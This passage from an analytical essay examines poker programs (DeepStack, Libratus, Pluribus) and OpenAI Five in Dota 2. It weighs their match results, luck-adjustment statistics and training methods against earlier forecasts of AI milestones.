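Moravčík and colleagues then removed much of the luck using AIVAT, a technique that adjusts the result whenever chance changes DeepStack's expected winnings. If a new card raises them from $50 to $400, for example, AIVAT subtracts $350 from the final result, because that gain was luck. It adds money back after a bad card in the same way. It also corrects for DeepStack's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. The adjustments average zero in the long run, so they favour neither side, even if the estimated values are inaccurate.

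AIVAT put the win rate at 486 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 40. In this study it reduced the spread of results by 85%, which makes each hand about as informative as 44 unadjusted ones. The adjustment could turn a player's win into an estimated loss. Martin Sturc won 515 mbb/game from DeepStack over 3,000 hands, but AIVAT estimated that he had been lucky and should have lost 70. The margin of error on that estimate was 119, so Sturc may still have been as good as the program. DeepStack beat the other ten players who completed their 3,000 hands by statistically significant margins.

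The main objection to DeepStack's result, raised by Brown and Sandholm, is that its opponents were not heads-up specialists. The International Federation of Poker helped to find them, and the researchers accepted anyone who registered as a professional. Only 11 of the 33 finished, and only the top three finishers won prizes, the largest being 5,000 Canadian dollars. The results support the objection. Two of the 11 finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/game even after the adjustment for luck, while a player who folds every hand loses 750, so these two were not playing expert heads-up poker. DeepStack's win rate was more than three times that of Libratus, but the difference is probably due more to the opponents than to the programs.

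The two teams also disagreed about how to compare programs. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, by 63 mbb/game. In *Science AMA Series*, Libratus's developers complained that DeepStack's team had never published a result against Baby Tartanian8 and had refused an offer of a match. Moravčík and colleagues argue that matches between programs are a poor guide to how much a strategy could lose to the opponent best able to exploit it. They prefer a test called local best response, which uses a program's exact probabilities to search for ways to exploit it. It won more than 3,000 mbb/game from leading programs of the older type and lost at least 350 to DeepStack. This is good evidence that DeepStack was hard to exploit, though a better search might still find a weakness. It doesn't show how DeepStack would have done against the best humans.

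### The January 2017 match

Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists, Les, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, at a Pittsburgh casino from 11 to 30 January 2017. It won 147 mbb/game overall and finished ahead of each of them.

With a $100 big blind, 147 mbb is $14.70 a hand, or $1,764,000 over 120,000 hands. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) gives a consistent final margin of $1,766,250, or 147.2 mbb/game. Carnegie Mellon University later announced a margin of "more than $1.8 million" and gave the win rate as 14.7 big blinds per game. That rate should be per hundred games, since 14.7 big blinds per game would have meant a loss of $176 million for the humans.

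Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that such a result would be very unlikely if the two sides were equal. This p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game and a 95% range from roughly 70 to 225 mbb/game, all of which is above the 50 mbb/game that professionals consider a sizeable margin. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not strictly true because both sides changed their play during the match.

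The humans were close for the first week, trailing by only about $50,000 after the sixth day. That night they studied the records and decided to reraise every hand, which none of them would normally do. They lost heavily the next day, partly through bad luck. Kim later told Aupperlee, for *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, that they had been "one step behind Libratus every day". He said each weakness they thought they had found either had never existed or was gone when they came back.

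Libratus won faster as the match went on. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reports that it led by $459,154 after 49,240 hands, or 93 mbb/game. Over the remaining hands it won about 185 mbb/game. The overnight repairs may have caused the increase, but the humans were also tired and discouraged by then. Luck alone could also explain the difference, so the match does not show how much the repairs mattered.

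### Was Libratus superhuman?

Several conditions favoured the humans. The four players received the records of their hands every night and planned together. In *Science AMA Series*, the developers add that the players could look for clues in how long Libratus took to act, while Libratus had to ignore the humans' timing. The players also had 20 days to find a weakness, much longer than people usually get against a new program.

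Other conditions helped Libratus. Each player had to play 1,500 hands a day, two at a time, and Kim admitted making many big mistakes towards the end. The players also did not have the software that online professionals normally use to display statistics about an opponent, so McAulay said they could not tell whether Libratus was folding less or they were being paranoid. A supercomputer also worked on Libratus's weaknesses every night.

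The rules also made the problem smaller. Both players' stacks were reset to 200 big blinds before every hand, which made results easier to compare but meant that a program needed a strategy for only one starting amount. In ordinary play, stacks change as people win and lose. The use of mirrored cards favoured neither side.

In a blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems, a group at Utrecht University, objects that heads-up poker is a different, more mathematical game than poker at a full table. It rewards choosing at random in the right proportions, which people do badly. This is a fair reason not to call Libratus superhuman at poker in general, but it doesn't weaken the claim about heads-up play, where randomising well is part of the skill.

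The choice of human players is a better reason for doubt. A ranking that Polk posted in February 2015 put Polk first, Kim second and Li third. Polk and Li had together won more from Claudico than the human team's net margin, but neither played Libratus. Kim played it and lost the least of the four humans who did. Humans had also beaten other humans by comparable margins. Ganzfried notes that Kim beat another leading specialist by 139 mbb/game in 2015 and that Polk won a similar challenge by 247 in 2013. But those matches lasted only 15,000 hands each, and judging by the spread in DeepStack's raw results, luck would typically shift the win rate over that many hands by nearly 200 mbb/game.

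Libratus beat four specialists, including one near the top of the rankings, over eight times as many hands and with much of the luck removed. Polk or Li might have lost by less, but probably neither was enough better than Kim to overturn a margin of 147. The evidence supports calling Libratus superhuman at heads-up no-limit with fixed starting stacks, but not unbeatable, because the game is too large for anyone to calculate how much it would lose to a perfect opponent.

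Bowling's forecast was right on either reading. DeepStack beat professionals about a year and a half after he made it, and Libratus beat specialists about two months after that. Asked in December 2017 about games beyond poker, Libratus's developers named Dota 2 and StarCraft as possible next steps. They guessed that their line of research would spread to all imperfect-information games within 10 to 15 years, but gave no date for Dota 2 or StarCraft.

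## Six-player poker: Pluribus and the World Series of Poker forecast

Pluribus, the next program from Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played six-player poker, which is much closer than heads-up poker to the game in the survey's World Series question. Their July 2019 paper in *Science* reported that it had beaten elite professionals, and later graders used that result to judge the survey's poker forecast. However, Pluribus lost its main match in actual chips, and its published tests did not include a tournament.

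### What changes with a third player

In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. At an equilibrium, the opponent cannot win more by changing strategy, and because one player's winnings are the other's losses, no change by the opponent can make the first player do worse. That last inference fails with a third player, because a bad call can cost both the caller and the bluffer money, which the third player wins.

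Another problem is that players who each choose an equilibrium strategy independently may not end up in an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. If three players choose hours on a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium, and so do 1, 5 and 9, or 3, 7 and 11. But if one player takes 12 from the first set, another takes 5 from the second and the last takes 11 from the third, two of them end up only an hour apart.

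No known method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium quickly in games of this kind. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed instead for a program that consistently beat strong professionals. They still used counterfactual regret minimisation, the self-play method behind Libratus. With six players, this method may never reach an equilibrium, but it does guarantee that over many simulated hands, the program does about as well on average as the best single fixed strategy would have done in its place.

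Six-player poker may also be easier in practice than the theory suggests. Good players fold most of their hands at the first decision, so few usually reach the later rounds, and the rules forbid players to team up. These two facts probably explain part of Pluribus's success, though nobody has proved this.

### A base strategy for $144

Like Libratus, Pluribus started from a blueprint strategy, which it learned entirely by playing against itself. It considered between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision and grouped similar hands together after the first betting round.

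The blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Brown and Sandholm estimated that this would cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus's blueprint had used about 1,200 times as much computing. The $144 covers only the final run, not the researchers' time or the earlier versions they used to choose the bet sizes.

Part of the saving came from giving less weight to early rounds of self-play, when the program made more mistakes. In the ordinary method every round counts equally, so after 100 rounds the first one, which is random play, still carries 1% of the weight. Pluribus at first weighted each round by its number, which cuts the first round's share to 2/(100 × 101), or about 0.02%. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) estimates a threefold gain from this change.

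Some of what Pluribus learned matched human advice. It stopped "limping" (entering the pot by calling the big blind instead of raising), except from the small blind, the seat that has already paid half that amount. But it often opened the betting in a round after calling in the previous one, which many players consider a mistake.

### Search that stops early

Pluribus followed the blueprint in the first betting round unless an opponent bet an unusual amount. From the second round on, it computed a finer strategy for the current situation. Libratus had always calculated to the end of the hand, which takes far too long with several players, but Pluribus could stop sooner. If more than two players reached the second round, it looked ahead only to the start of the third round or to just after the second raise, whichever came first. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping early cut the computing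 and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

Pluribus had to assign a value to each position where its calculation stopped, and that value depends on how the players continue. It let each simulated player choose among four ways to play the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and three versions of it that favoured folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, the program multiplied every probability of folding by five and then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%. A player who would fold 20% of the time, call 40% and raise 40% under the blueprint would fold 56% of the time in this version.

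These choices make lopsided play less profitable. If Pluribus bluffed too often, its simulated opponents would switch to the version that calls more, and the bluffs would lose money. If it bet only with strong hands, they would switch to the version that folds more, and the strong hands would earn little. The search therefore settles on a mixture of bluffs and strong hands that does reasonably well against all four versions. In an earlier two-player program, only the opponent could switch, which made the program too cautious, so Brown and Sandholm let Pluribus switch too.

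Pluribus also had to estimate which cards each player might hold. It began each hand by treating all 1,326 possible pairs of private cards as equally likely, then updated the probabilities after each betting round, assuming that its opponents had played as it would have. It worked out a strategy for every pair it might hold before acting on its real cards, so that its bets would not reveal them.

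The assumption about opponents is risky, and Pluribus lacked the safety check that Libratus mostly used. Brown and Sandholm accepted the risk because search without the check is about four times faster and usually wins more in practice. They reduced the risk by always recalculating from the start of the current betting round and allowing for opponents who had played that round differently.

During a match, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors without graphics cards. It averaged 20 seconds a hand when playing copies of itself, about twice as fast as professionals. Its strategy did not adapt to its opponents.

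### The two experiments

Thirteen professionals took part in the main experiment, including all four who had lost to Libratus. Each had won at least $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days, with five of them at a time facing one copy of Pluribus. Every player began each hand with $10,000 in chips, or 100 big blinds.

The humans could take as long as they liked over each decision. They knew which player was Pluribus, and each human kept the same alias throughout, so they could study one another's habits. Unlike Libratus's opponents, they could not plan together, because the organisers asked them not to discuss the experiment or find out who the others were. They usually played four tables at once.

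The money at stake was small for players at this level. Each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, and the rate rose by half a cent for each extra mbb/game won. This is equivalent to playing with a $5 big blind and no risk of losing money.

In the other experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Elias held four World Poker Tour titles, and Ferguson had won the World Series Main Event in 2000. The copies had no information about who their opponents were, so they could not team up. To reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and compared the two results.

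The table gives Pluribus's winnings after the adjustment for luck. For the five-copy matches, the figure is what the human lost per hand.

| Match | Hands | Win rate (mbb/game) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Five copies against Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Five copies against Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
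| Five copies, both humans combined | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |

The p-values are one-tailed, so they count only results in Pluribus's favour. A two-tailed test, which also allows for Pluribus being worse than the humans, doubles them, and the main result then narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The players also played 13 more hands than planned. Brown and Sandholm excluded these, but including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9, which shows how much a few big pots can matter even after the adjustment. The two experiments together are more convincing than either alone. If Pluribus had no advantage in either format, results this good would turn up about once in 500 tries.

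Carnegie Mellon University quoted Sandholm as saying that Pluribus had achieved superhuman performance, but the main experiment does not quite establish that. If Pluribus won 48 mbb/game, the five humans lost about 10 each on average, and a professional who was better than the others could also have made a profit. One participant finished 142 mbb/game ahead over 9,121 hands, after a lighter adjustment for luck. The standard error was 86, so that player may have been better than Pluribus or just lucky.

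The five-copy matches are a more direct test, because a player as good as Pluribus should roughly break even in them. Elias, whom Brown and Sandholm describe as elite in this form of poker, probably was not as good. In theory, though, five identical players can make a sixth lose even if the sixth's different style is equally sound. There is good evidence that Pluribus was better than the average elite professional, but weaker evidence that it was better than the best one.

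### The chips Pluribus lost

TechSpot wrote that Pluribus had won a virtual $48,000, which is 48 mbb/game over 10,000 hands with a $100 big blind. Facebook AI said the program would have won about $5 a hand if each chip had been worth a dollar.

Without adjustment for luck, Pluribus lost the main experiment by 70 mbb/game, with a standard error of 88, according to Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. In chips, it finished roughly $70,000 behind. The results that Brown and Sandholm published in 2019 for the 13 humans also add up to a lead for the group, of about 73 mbb/game, because the lighter adjustment in that table removed little of the luck.

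Pluribus lost chips in the unadjusted result, but that result is too noisy to show which side was better. If the two sides were evenly matched, Pluribus would finish at least this far behind about one time in five. If its true win rate was 48 mbb/game, it would still do this badly about one time in eleven.

The adjusted figure comes from AIVAT, the technique that DeepStack's developers had used to reduce the effect of luck. It lowered the standard error from 88 to 25, which made each hand about as informative as 12 unadjusted ones. Without it, the players would have needed some 124,000 hands to get the same precision, or about four months of full-time play at their usual pace of 180 hands an hour.

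AIVAT is guaranteed to be unbiased only if researchers fix its estimates of each situation's value before they see the data. When Kim and Sandholm instead tuned the estimates on the Pluribus hands to make the results look as precise as possible, all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/game. This is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With different tuning, they could produce apparent proof that any given player had won or that the same player had lost.

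Kim and Sandholm stress that they are not criticizing the 2019 result, which they call correct, and that they know of no study that tuned its estimates in this way. However, Sandholm co-wrote both papers, and outsiders cannot easily check the figure of 48 because the full adjustment requires the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Kim and Sandholm did not have these probabilities. Using the public hand records, they got losses of between 22 and 98 mbb/game, with standard errors of 75 to 99. These results are compatible with a true win rate of 48 but do not confirm it. The adjusted figure is still much better evidence than the chip count, because the method is sound and the five-copy matches support the same conclusion.

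### What "win the World Series" could mean

Literally winning the Main Event would be an impractical test for the survey's poker question. In a field of about 8,500, an average player has a 1 in 8,500 chance of winning, and a player with five times that chance would win once in 1,700 attempts on average. Since the event takes place once a year, the stronger player would need nearly 1,200 years to have an even chance of winning at least once.

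Reading the question as "well enough that it could win" makes the standard too low, since almost anyone who enters could win with enough luck. The only useful reading is an intermediate one, in which the program should play as well as the strong professionals who have the best chances.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, was still unsure in 2020 whether Pluribus had reached that standard. The World Series also includes events in other kinds of poker, such as Omaha and seven-card stud, and Grace did not know how hard these would be for a program. Poker players who replied thought these other games mattered little. The Main Event is no-limit Texas hold'em, so a program could win the best-known title without playing the other games. Stud has fixed bet sizes, which should make it easier, and Omaha has more cards but limits how much a player can bet. However, the leading programs would have needed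 a lot of human work to switch between games.

Differences between the Main Event and Pluribus's matches are a stronger reason for doubt. Main Event tables seat nine or ten players instead of six. Stacks grow and shrink during the Main Event, while Pluribus started every hand with 100 big blinds. *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (2025) points out that mainstream research on poker programs has generally ignored changing stacks.

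Tournaments also pay by finishing position, so chips are not worth a fixed amount of money. The independent chip model, which tournament players use to value their stacks, assumes that a player's chance of finishing first equals that player's share of the chips. Suppose three players remain with equal stacks, and the prizes are $500, $300 and $200. Each stack is worth $333. If two players bet all their chips against each other with equal chances of winning, the loser gets $200, and the winner has two thirds of the chips and can expect $433. The bet is therefore worth about $317 to each of them, $17 less than declining it, while the third player's expected prize rises by $33. A player would have to win 57% of the time to justify the bet.

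A program that, like Pluribus, tries only to win chips would take too many of these gambles and earn less prize money. But the survey question was about winning, and in the same model an even bet for all one's chips doesn't change the chance of first place. A player with a one-third chance would have a two-thirds chance after winning the bet, and would win it half the time. The prize structure therefore matters less to this forecast than to a professional's income.

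The replies to Grace also raised the problem of weak opponents, since the Main Event attracts thousands of amateurs. A professional who notices that someone plays 95% of hands will change strategy to take that person's money faster, while Pluribus would have kept the same strategy. It would still have profited from such mistakes, but probably less than the best humans do. Its advantage over professionals would be largest at a table of experts, which is where Brown and Sandholm tested it.

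### Grading the forecast

Later graders mostly counted the milestone as met. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that all three judges who assessed the survey's milestones agreed that Pluribus met this one in the same year as the panel's median forecast. Levermore (2023) also marked it as met, as did Zhang and colleagues.

On this lenient reading, the forecast was very close. The panel's simplest median was mid-2019, and Brown and Sandholm submitted their paper on 31 May of that year. By the survey's definition, the task may have become feasible some months earlier, which would make the forecast slightly too late.

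Read strictly, the forecast would require a program to show the necessary skill at tournament poker, and nobody appears to have published such a result against professionals. In 2008 Ganzfried and Sandholm computed a strategy for tournaments with three players left, but it only allowed players to fold or bet everything. Researchers are still working on tournament strategy, for example in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026).

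The lack of a test is weak evidence of how hard the task is. Brown told Scientific American that the team would "close the books on poker now" (*Humans Fold*). Brown and Sandholm also kept the code private, because people play poker for money and could misuse the code. The annual competition between poker programs ended in 2018, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), so other developers had no obvious place to show a tournament program.

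A well-funded lab could probably have built a tournament program in 2019. At $144 each, 100 blueprints for different stack sizes would have cost about $14,000. Blueprints for nine players would have cost more, but the same search method should have worked, since most players fold early at large tables too. The panel's three-year forecast was therefore about right on the lenient reading and probably on the strict one as well, though confirming that would require an actual tournament program.

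## Dota 2: OpenAI Five, 2017–2019

None of the researcher surveys asked about Dota 2, so the main dated prediction came from OpenAI, which was building the program. In August 2017 it told the public to expect a five-player team at the next year's world championship. The team lost there in August 2018 and beat the reigning champions in April 2019, in a reduced version of the game.

### The target OpenAI set itself

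OpenAI's first Dota program played one-on-one matches. On 10 August 2017 it beat SumaiL, a 2015 world champion, according to Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion*. The next day it beat Dendi, a 2011 champion, on stage at The International, the game's annual world championship. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, guessed that the program could play only the match-up in which both players use the hero Shadow Fiend.

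According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the program went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals within a month, which may explain the ambitious target that followed. OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), named a team of five programs as the next step but gave no date. Synced (2018) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said after Dendi's defeat that people should "wait for next year's The International". Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* (2017) also reported that OpenAI hoped to master the five-player game by then.

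In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) repeated its goal of beating a team of top professionals that August, "subject only to a limited set of heroes", and warned that the program might not succeed. The developers had expected the program to lose badly to an amateur team and a semi-professional one, but by then it had won two of its first three games against each. Rock Paper Shotgun's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots sets their sights on the big leagues* commented that a victory in August no longer seemed far-fetched. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) was more cautious, pointing out that the program could not yet master the whole game.

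The record of predictions for Dota 2 is thin compared with poker's. It consists of OpenAI's target and a few reactions to it, and nobody gave a probability. A target also differs from a median forecast, because a company may announce a date it thinks it will probably miss.

OpenAI found that existing techniques were enough for Dota 2 when it ran them on far more computers. A game involves some 20,000 decisions, and many of them bring a benefit only minutes later. Most researchers in the field, including OpenAI's own, had believed that such long games would require fundamentally new techniques, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program sets large goals and then works out the small steps.

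### One network in five copies

OpenAI Five used five copies of the same network, each controlling one hero. About seven times a second, each copy received some 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and chose an action, such as attacking, along with a target or a place on the map. The network was recurrent, so it passed a memory from each step to the next and could keep track of things that were no longer visible. The copies could not send each other messages. Their inputs differed in only a few ways, one of which was the hero each copy controlled.

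The copies learned by self-play with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Berner and colleagues used it roughly as follows:

1. Thousands of processors run games in which the network assigns a probability to every available action and picks one at random in those proportions.
2. At each step the network also estimates how much reward is still to come. Comparing this estimate with what happens next shows whether the action did better or worse than expected.
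3. The algorithm makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. It limits each change, so that a few lucky games can't ruin a good strategy. At OpenAI's setting, an action with a probability of 10% earned no further credit once an update had raised it to 12%.
5. The game machines download the new network and carry on.

The loop had to be quick. Training slowed noticeably if the network learned from games that were only a few minutes out of date.

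A win or loss gives the program only one signal for thousands of decisions, so OpenAI also rewarded things that good players try to do. Each hero received 5 points for a win, 2.25 when its team destroyed one of the enemy's outermost towers, and 0.006 for each unit of gold the hero gained. It lost a point for dying. The other team's average reward was then subtracted from each hero's, since anything that helps one side hurts the other. In a small experiment that scored only wins and losses, the network still learned to beat a simple hand-written program, but much more slowly.

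This kind of training gives later rewards less weight than immediate ones. By the end, OpenAI had set the discount so that a reward almost ten minutes away counted for half its value. In the paper that introduced PPO, the longest delay at which a reward kept half its value was half a second.

A setting called *team spirit* controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards. With team spirit *τ*, a hero receives (1 − *τ*) times its own reward plus *τ* times the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, for an average of 2. With a team spirit of 0.3, the first hero gets 7.6 points and the others get 0.6 each. With a team spirit of 1, everyone gets 2, so a hero has no incentive to take gold that a teammate could use better. OpenAI started at 0.3, because heroes learn basic skills faster when their rewards depend mostly on their own actions, and raised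 the setting to 1 during training.

### Ten months of training and surgery

OpenAI trained the program from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, though restarts and reversals left only about 180 days of effective training. During that time, the game's publisher, Valve, repeatedly changed the rules, and OpenAI expanded the program's inputs and available actions. Such changes often alter the size of a neural network, and developers usually respond by retraining it from scratch.

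OpenAI instead modified the trained network, a process the team called *surgery*. To widen a layer, for example, the team added units whose connections to the next layer were set to zero. The network then behaved exactly as before, and further training changed those connections where that helped. In the largest operation, on 26 August 2018, three days after the defeats at The International, OpenAI doubled the size of the recurrent layer and increased the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. The team used small random values for that operation, because with zeros the new units would all have stayed identical. It carried out more than 20 operations in all. It also moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before playing the world champions.

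By that match, the computers updating the network had used about 770 petaflop/s-days (770 days of work at 10^15 calculations a second), or nearly 7 × 10^22 calculations. These computers accounted for about 30% of the cost, and most of the rest went on playing the games. Brockman put the program's total experience at 45,000 years of play, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019).

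After the match, OpenAI trained a second network from scratch with the final settings. Training took about two months and a fifth of the computation used for the first. The new network won more than 98% of its games against the program that had beaten the champions, so that program had been far from the method's limit.

### From the benchmark to the world champions

The table gives the results against strong teams from August 2018 onwards, as listed by Berner and colleagues.

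| Date | Opponent | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five commentators and former professionals | Won 2–1 | Public |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Lost 1–2 | Private |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Lost 0–1 | The International |
| 23 August 2018 | "Chinese Legends" | Lost 0–1 | The International |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Won 3–0 | Private |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Won 4–0 | Private |
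| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Won 3–0 | Private |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Won 2–0 | Public |

The August benchmark was the program's first public test against very strong players. The five humans ranked above 99.95% of players, and four had played professionally. The program won each of the first two games within 25 minutes. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes. The audience deliberately chose a bad lineup, and the humans won.

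The rules still favoured the program that day. Each team normally has one courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes, but the benchmark allowed several. On 18 August, four days before The International, OpenAI switched to a single courier and removed some of the network's inputs. The paper's table of changes labels these inputs "cheating" observations but does not explain what they were, which makes the benchmark result harder to interpret.

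In the last days before the tournament, the team also adjusted the training settings by hand in the hope of a sudden improvement. The program lost both games, in 52 and 46 minutes. Its style at the time suited short games. It grouped its heroes for large fights early and won quickly if they went well, but if the other team avoided those fights and collected gold, the program fell behind and could not recover. The final version still favored big fights but had learned to avoid them and gather resources when it was behind.

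OpenAI Five then won ten private games in a row against professional teams before it played OG, the 2018 champions of The International. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG picked unusual heroes to exploit the program's perceived weakness against early ambushes and unpredictable play. OG lost the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

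The limited choice of heroes helped the program. With only 17 available, there were 4,900,896 ways to fill two teams of five, few enough for OpenAI to compute the program's estimated chance of winning with every one of them in advance. With all 117 heroes, there would have been about 2 × 10^16, far too many to compute. During the draft, a simple search chose the hero that left the opponent's best reply as weak as possible. In the first game, the program's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% before OG's first pick to 65.1% after it. These estimates came from games between copies of the program, so they may not hold against humans, but no human team could have consulted anything similar.

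Two wins out of two are consistent with a true win rate as low as 22%. The ten private wins make such a low rate implausible, even though OpenAI was still changing the program and the other teams were weaker than OG. By the usual one-in-twenty standard, a program that won less than 78% of its games would be unlikely to win twelve in a row. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* argued that humans were still better at long-term decisions, and that OG might have done better if the program had not taken an early lead. This may be true, but getting ahead early is part of playing well. The program also recovered from a setback about five minutes into the first game, when OG killed several of its heroes.

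### Forty-two defeats in public

Over four days of public games, OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of its games. OpenAI counted a game as a win whenever the humans quit, and 3,140 of the 7,215 wins ended that way. Some teams quit as soon as they saw the heroes they would face. OpenAI Five's win rate in completed games was 99.0%.

Only 29 teams accounted for OpenAI Five's 42 defeats. The average team played just over two games. If every team had played about that many, with the same small chance of winning each time, nearly every defeat would have been to a different team. So some teams must have been much stronger than the rest, played many more games or found something that worked more than once. Berner and colleagues do not describe how the winning teams beat OpenAI Five, so there is no way to tell whether those teams used a repeatable trick or just played well.

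OpenAI had already seen repeated defeats in 2017, when one test player learned to beat the one-on-one program consistently. OpenAI then added more variation to the training games by randomly changing properties such as the heroes' health and speed, and the player began to lose. The player had probably found the kind of gap that self-play tends to leave, and the random changes forced the program to cope with unfamiliar situations. More varied training can close a particular gap, but the developers first need a human to find it.

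OG played the final version of OpenAI Five twice, while the professionals who faced the poker program Libratus had 20 days to look for weaknesses. The evidence that OpenAI Five was superhuman is therefore stronger for a first match against a team than for a long series.

### Which conditions mattered

The limit of 17 heroes changed the game most. In June 2018, OpenAI said that Dota with a restricted pool was very different from the game at the highest professional level, where teams choose from all the heroes. Professionals learn which heroes work well together and which counter others, and much of that knowledge was useless against OpenAI Five. OpenAI also barred three items and a power-up that let a player control several units at once, because supporting this would have required extra engineering.

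Hand-written scripts controlled the program's item purchases, the order in which it improved its abilities, the courier, and which items each hero kept ready. Berner and colleagues believe that the network could eventually have done these jobs better. If so, the scripts limited how well the program could play in the long run, but they also meant that it didn't have to learn an important part of strategy. Its play therefore didn't show that it could adapt its purchases to an opponent.

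OpenAI Five also received the state of the game as data, so it knew the health and items of every visible unit at every step, while a human has to move the view and click to check them. Rendering the screen would have multiplied the computation needed for training many times over. OpenAI's researchers thought that giving the program data instead of images made little difference to the comparison with humans. They are probably right about the choice of strategy, but knowing exactly how much health everyone has left must help in a fight among ten heroes.

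The programs' advantage in reaction time became much smaller over time. The one-on-one program reacted in 67 milliseconds on average and the June 2018 version of OpenAI Five in 80, much faster than any human. The final version took 167 to 267 milliseconds, averaging 217. People take about 250 in simple laboratory tests and are probably slower in the middle of a Dota game. The program also never got distracted, so it still had some advantage. The June 2018 version issued 150 to 170 actions a minute, so it was not winning by sheer volume of commands.

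Using five copies of one network made teamwork easier. Each copy had trained alongside players that behaved exactly as it did, and with team spirit at 1, none was rewarded for putting itself ahead of the team. The commentator Blitz, who played against an early version, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". Coordination did not depend entirely on identical copies, however. At the event with OG, OpenAI (2019) showed that the program also had a basic ability to play on a team with humans, although it had not been trained to do so.

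### Was the full game only a matter of more training?

To test part of this question, OpenAI trained networks with different numbers of heroes and compared how quickly they improved. Early in training, networks with 80 heroes improved about 80% as fast as those with 17. Berner and colleagues suggested that a program using the larger pool could reach a similar level with about 20% more training.

The researchers point out that the experiment behind that estimate covered only the early stages, and that the slowdown might get worse later. To make the comparison fair, they also tested every network with the same five heroes. The experiment therefore measured how much the extra heroes delayed progress with those five, not how well the program played the other 75.

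Some heroes and items were harder to learn than the average suggests. The program never learned to use the hero Earthshaker well, because it struggled with the geometry of an ability that creates a wall across the map. When OpenAI trained its second network, an item called the Divine Rapier made it play worse, and it improved again only after the team banned the item. The Rapier falls to the ground when its owner dies, so either team can pick it up, and the researchers suspect this made the rewards too erratic to learn from. The first network handled the item, which was introduced later in its training. Adding everything at once might therefore have caused problems that more computing power alone would not have solved.

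In June 2018, both teams had to use the same five heroes, and the program could not use wards, which reveal parts of the map, or fight Roshan, a powerful monster whose defeat gives a team a large advantage. OpenAI had removed all these restrictions by April 2019. There was also plenty of room for improvement, since the second network was much stronger than the first and took a fifth of the computation. A version with most of the heroes would probably have reached professional level within another year or so, although the heroes and items that control several units would have needed new engineering as well as training. OpenAI retired the program instead of building that version.

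Brockman's date was too early, whether or not the restrictions count. He gave the project a year, but OpenAI Five took 20 months to beat the world's best team, OG. The June 2018 wording allowed a limited set of heroes but no other exceptions, and the OG match narrowly fell short of a strict reading of it because certain items were banned. The 2017 statement mentioned no exceptions, and OpenAI never fully met it.

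### The Grok challenge

A more recent proposal included some of these conditions from the start. On 25 November 2025, according to Sheep Esports, Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team at League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. Under the constraints quoted by GameRevolution, Grok could see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no better than normal human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a person.

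These two rules would settle the arguments about data and speed that followed OpenAI Five. They do not specify which characters the teams could choose, how many games they would play or whether the humans could practise against Grok first. Musk also said Grok 5 could play any game just by reading the instructions. A general model that learned League of Legends that way would be a very different achievement from a network trained on thousands of years of play, but the rules do not prohibit special training.

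PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends* notes that Musk did not name a team. The reigning world champions, T1, quickly replied that they were ready, and a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, answered "let's discuss". Outlook Respawn reports that T1's best-known player, Faker, predicted on 18 December 2025 that the team would win. Doublelift, a former professional, offered to shave his head if he lost to Grok.

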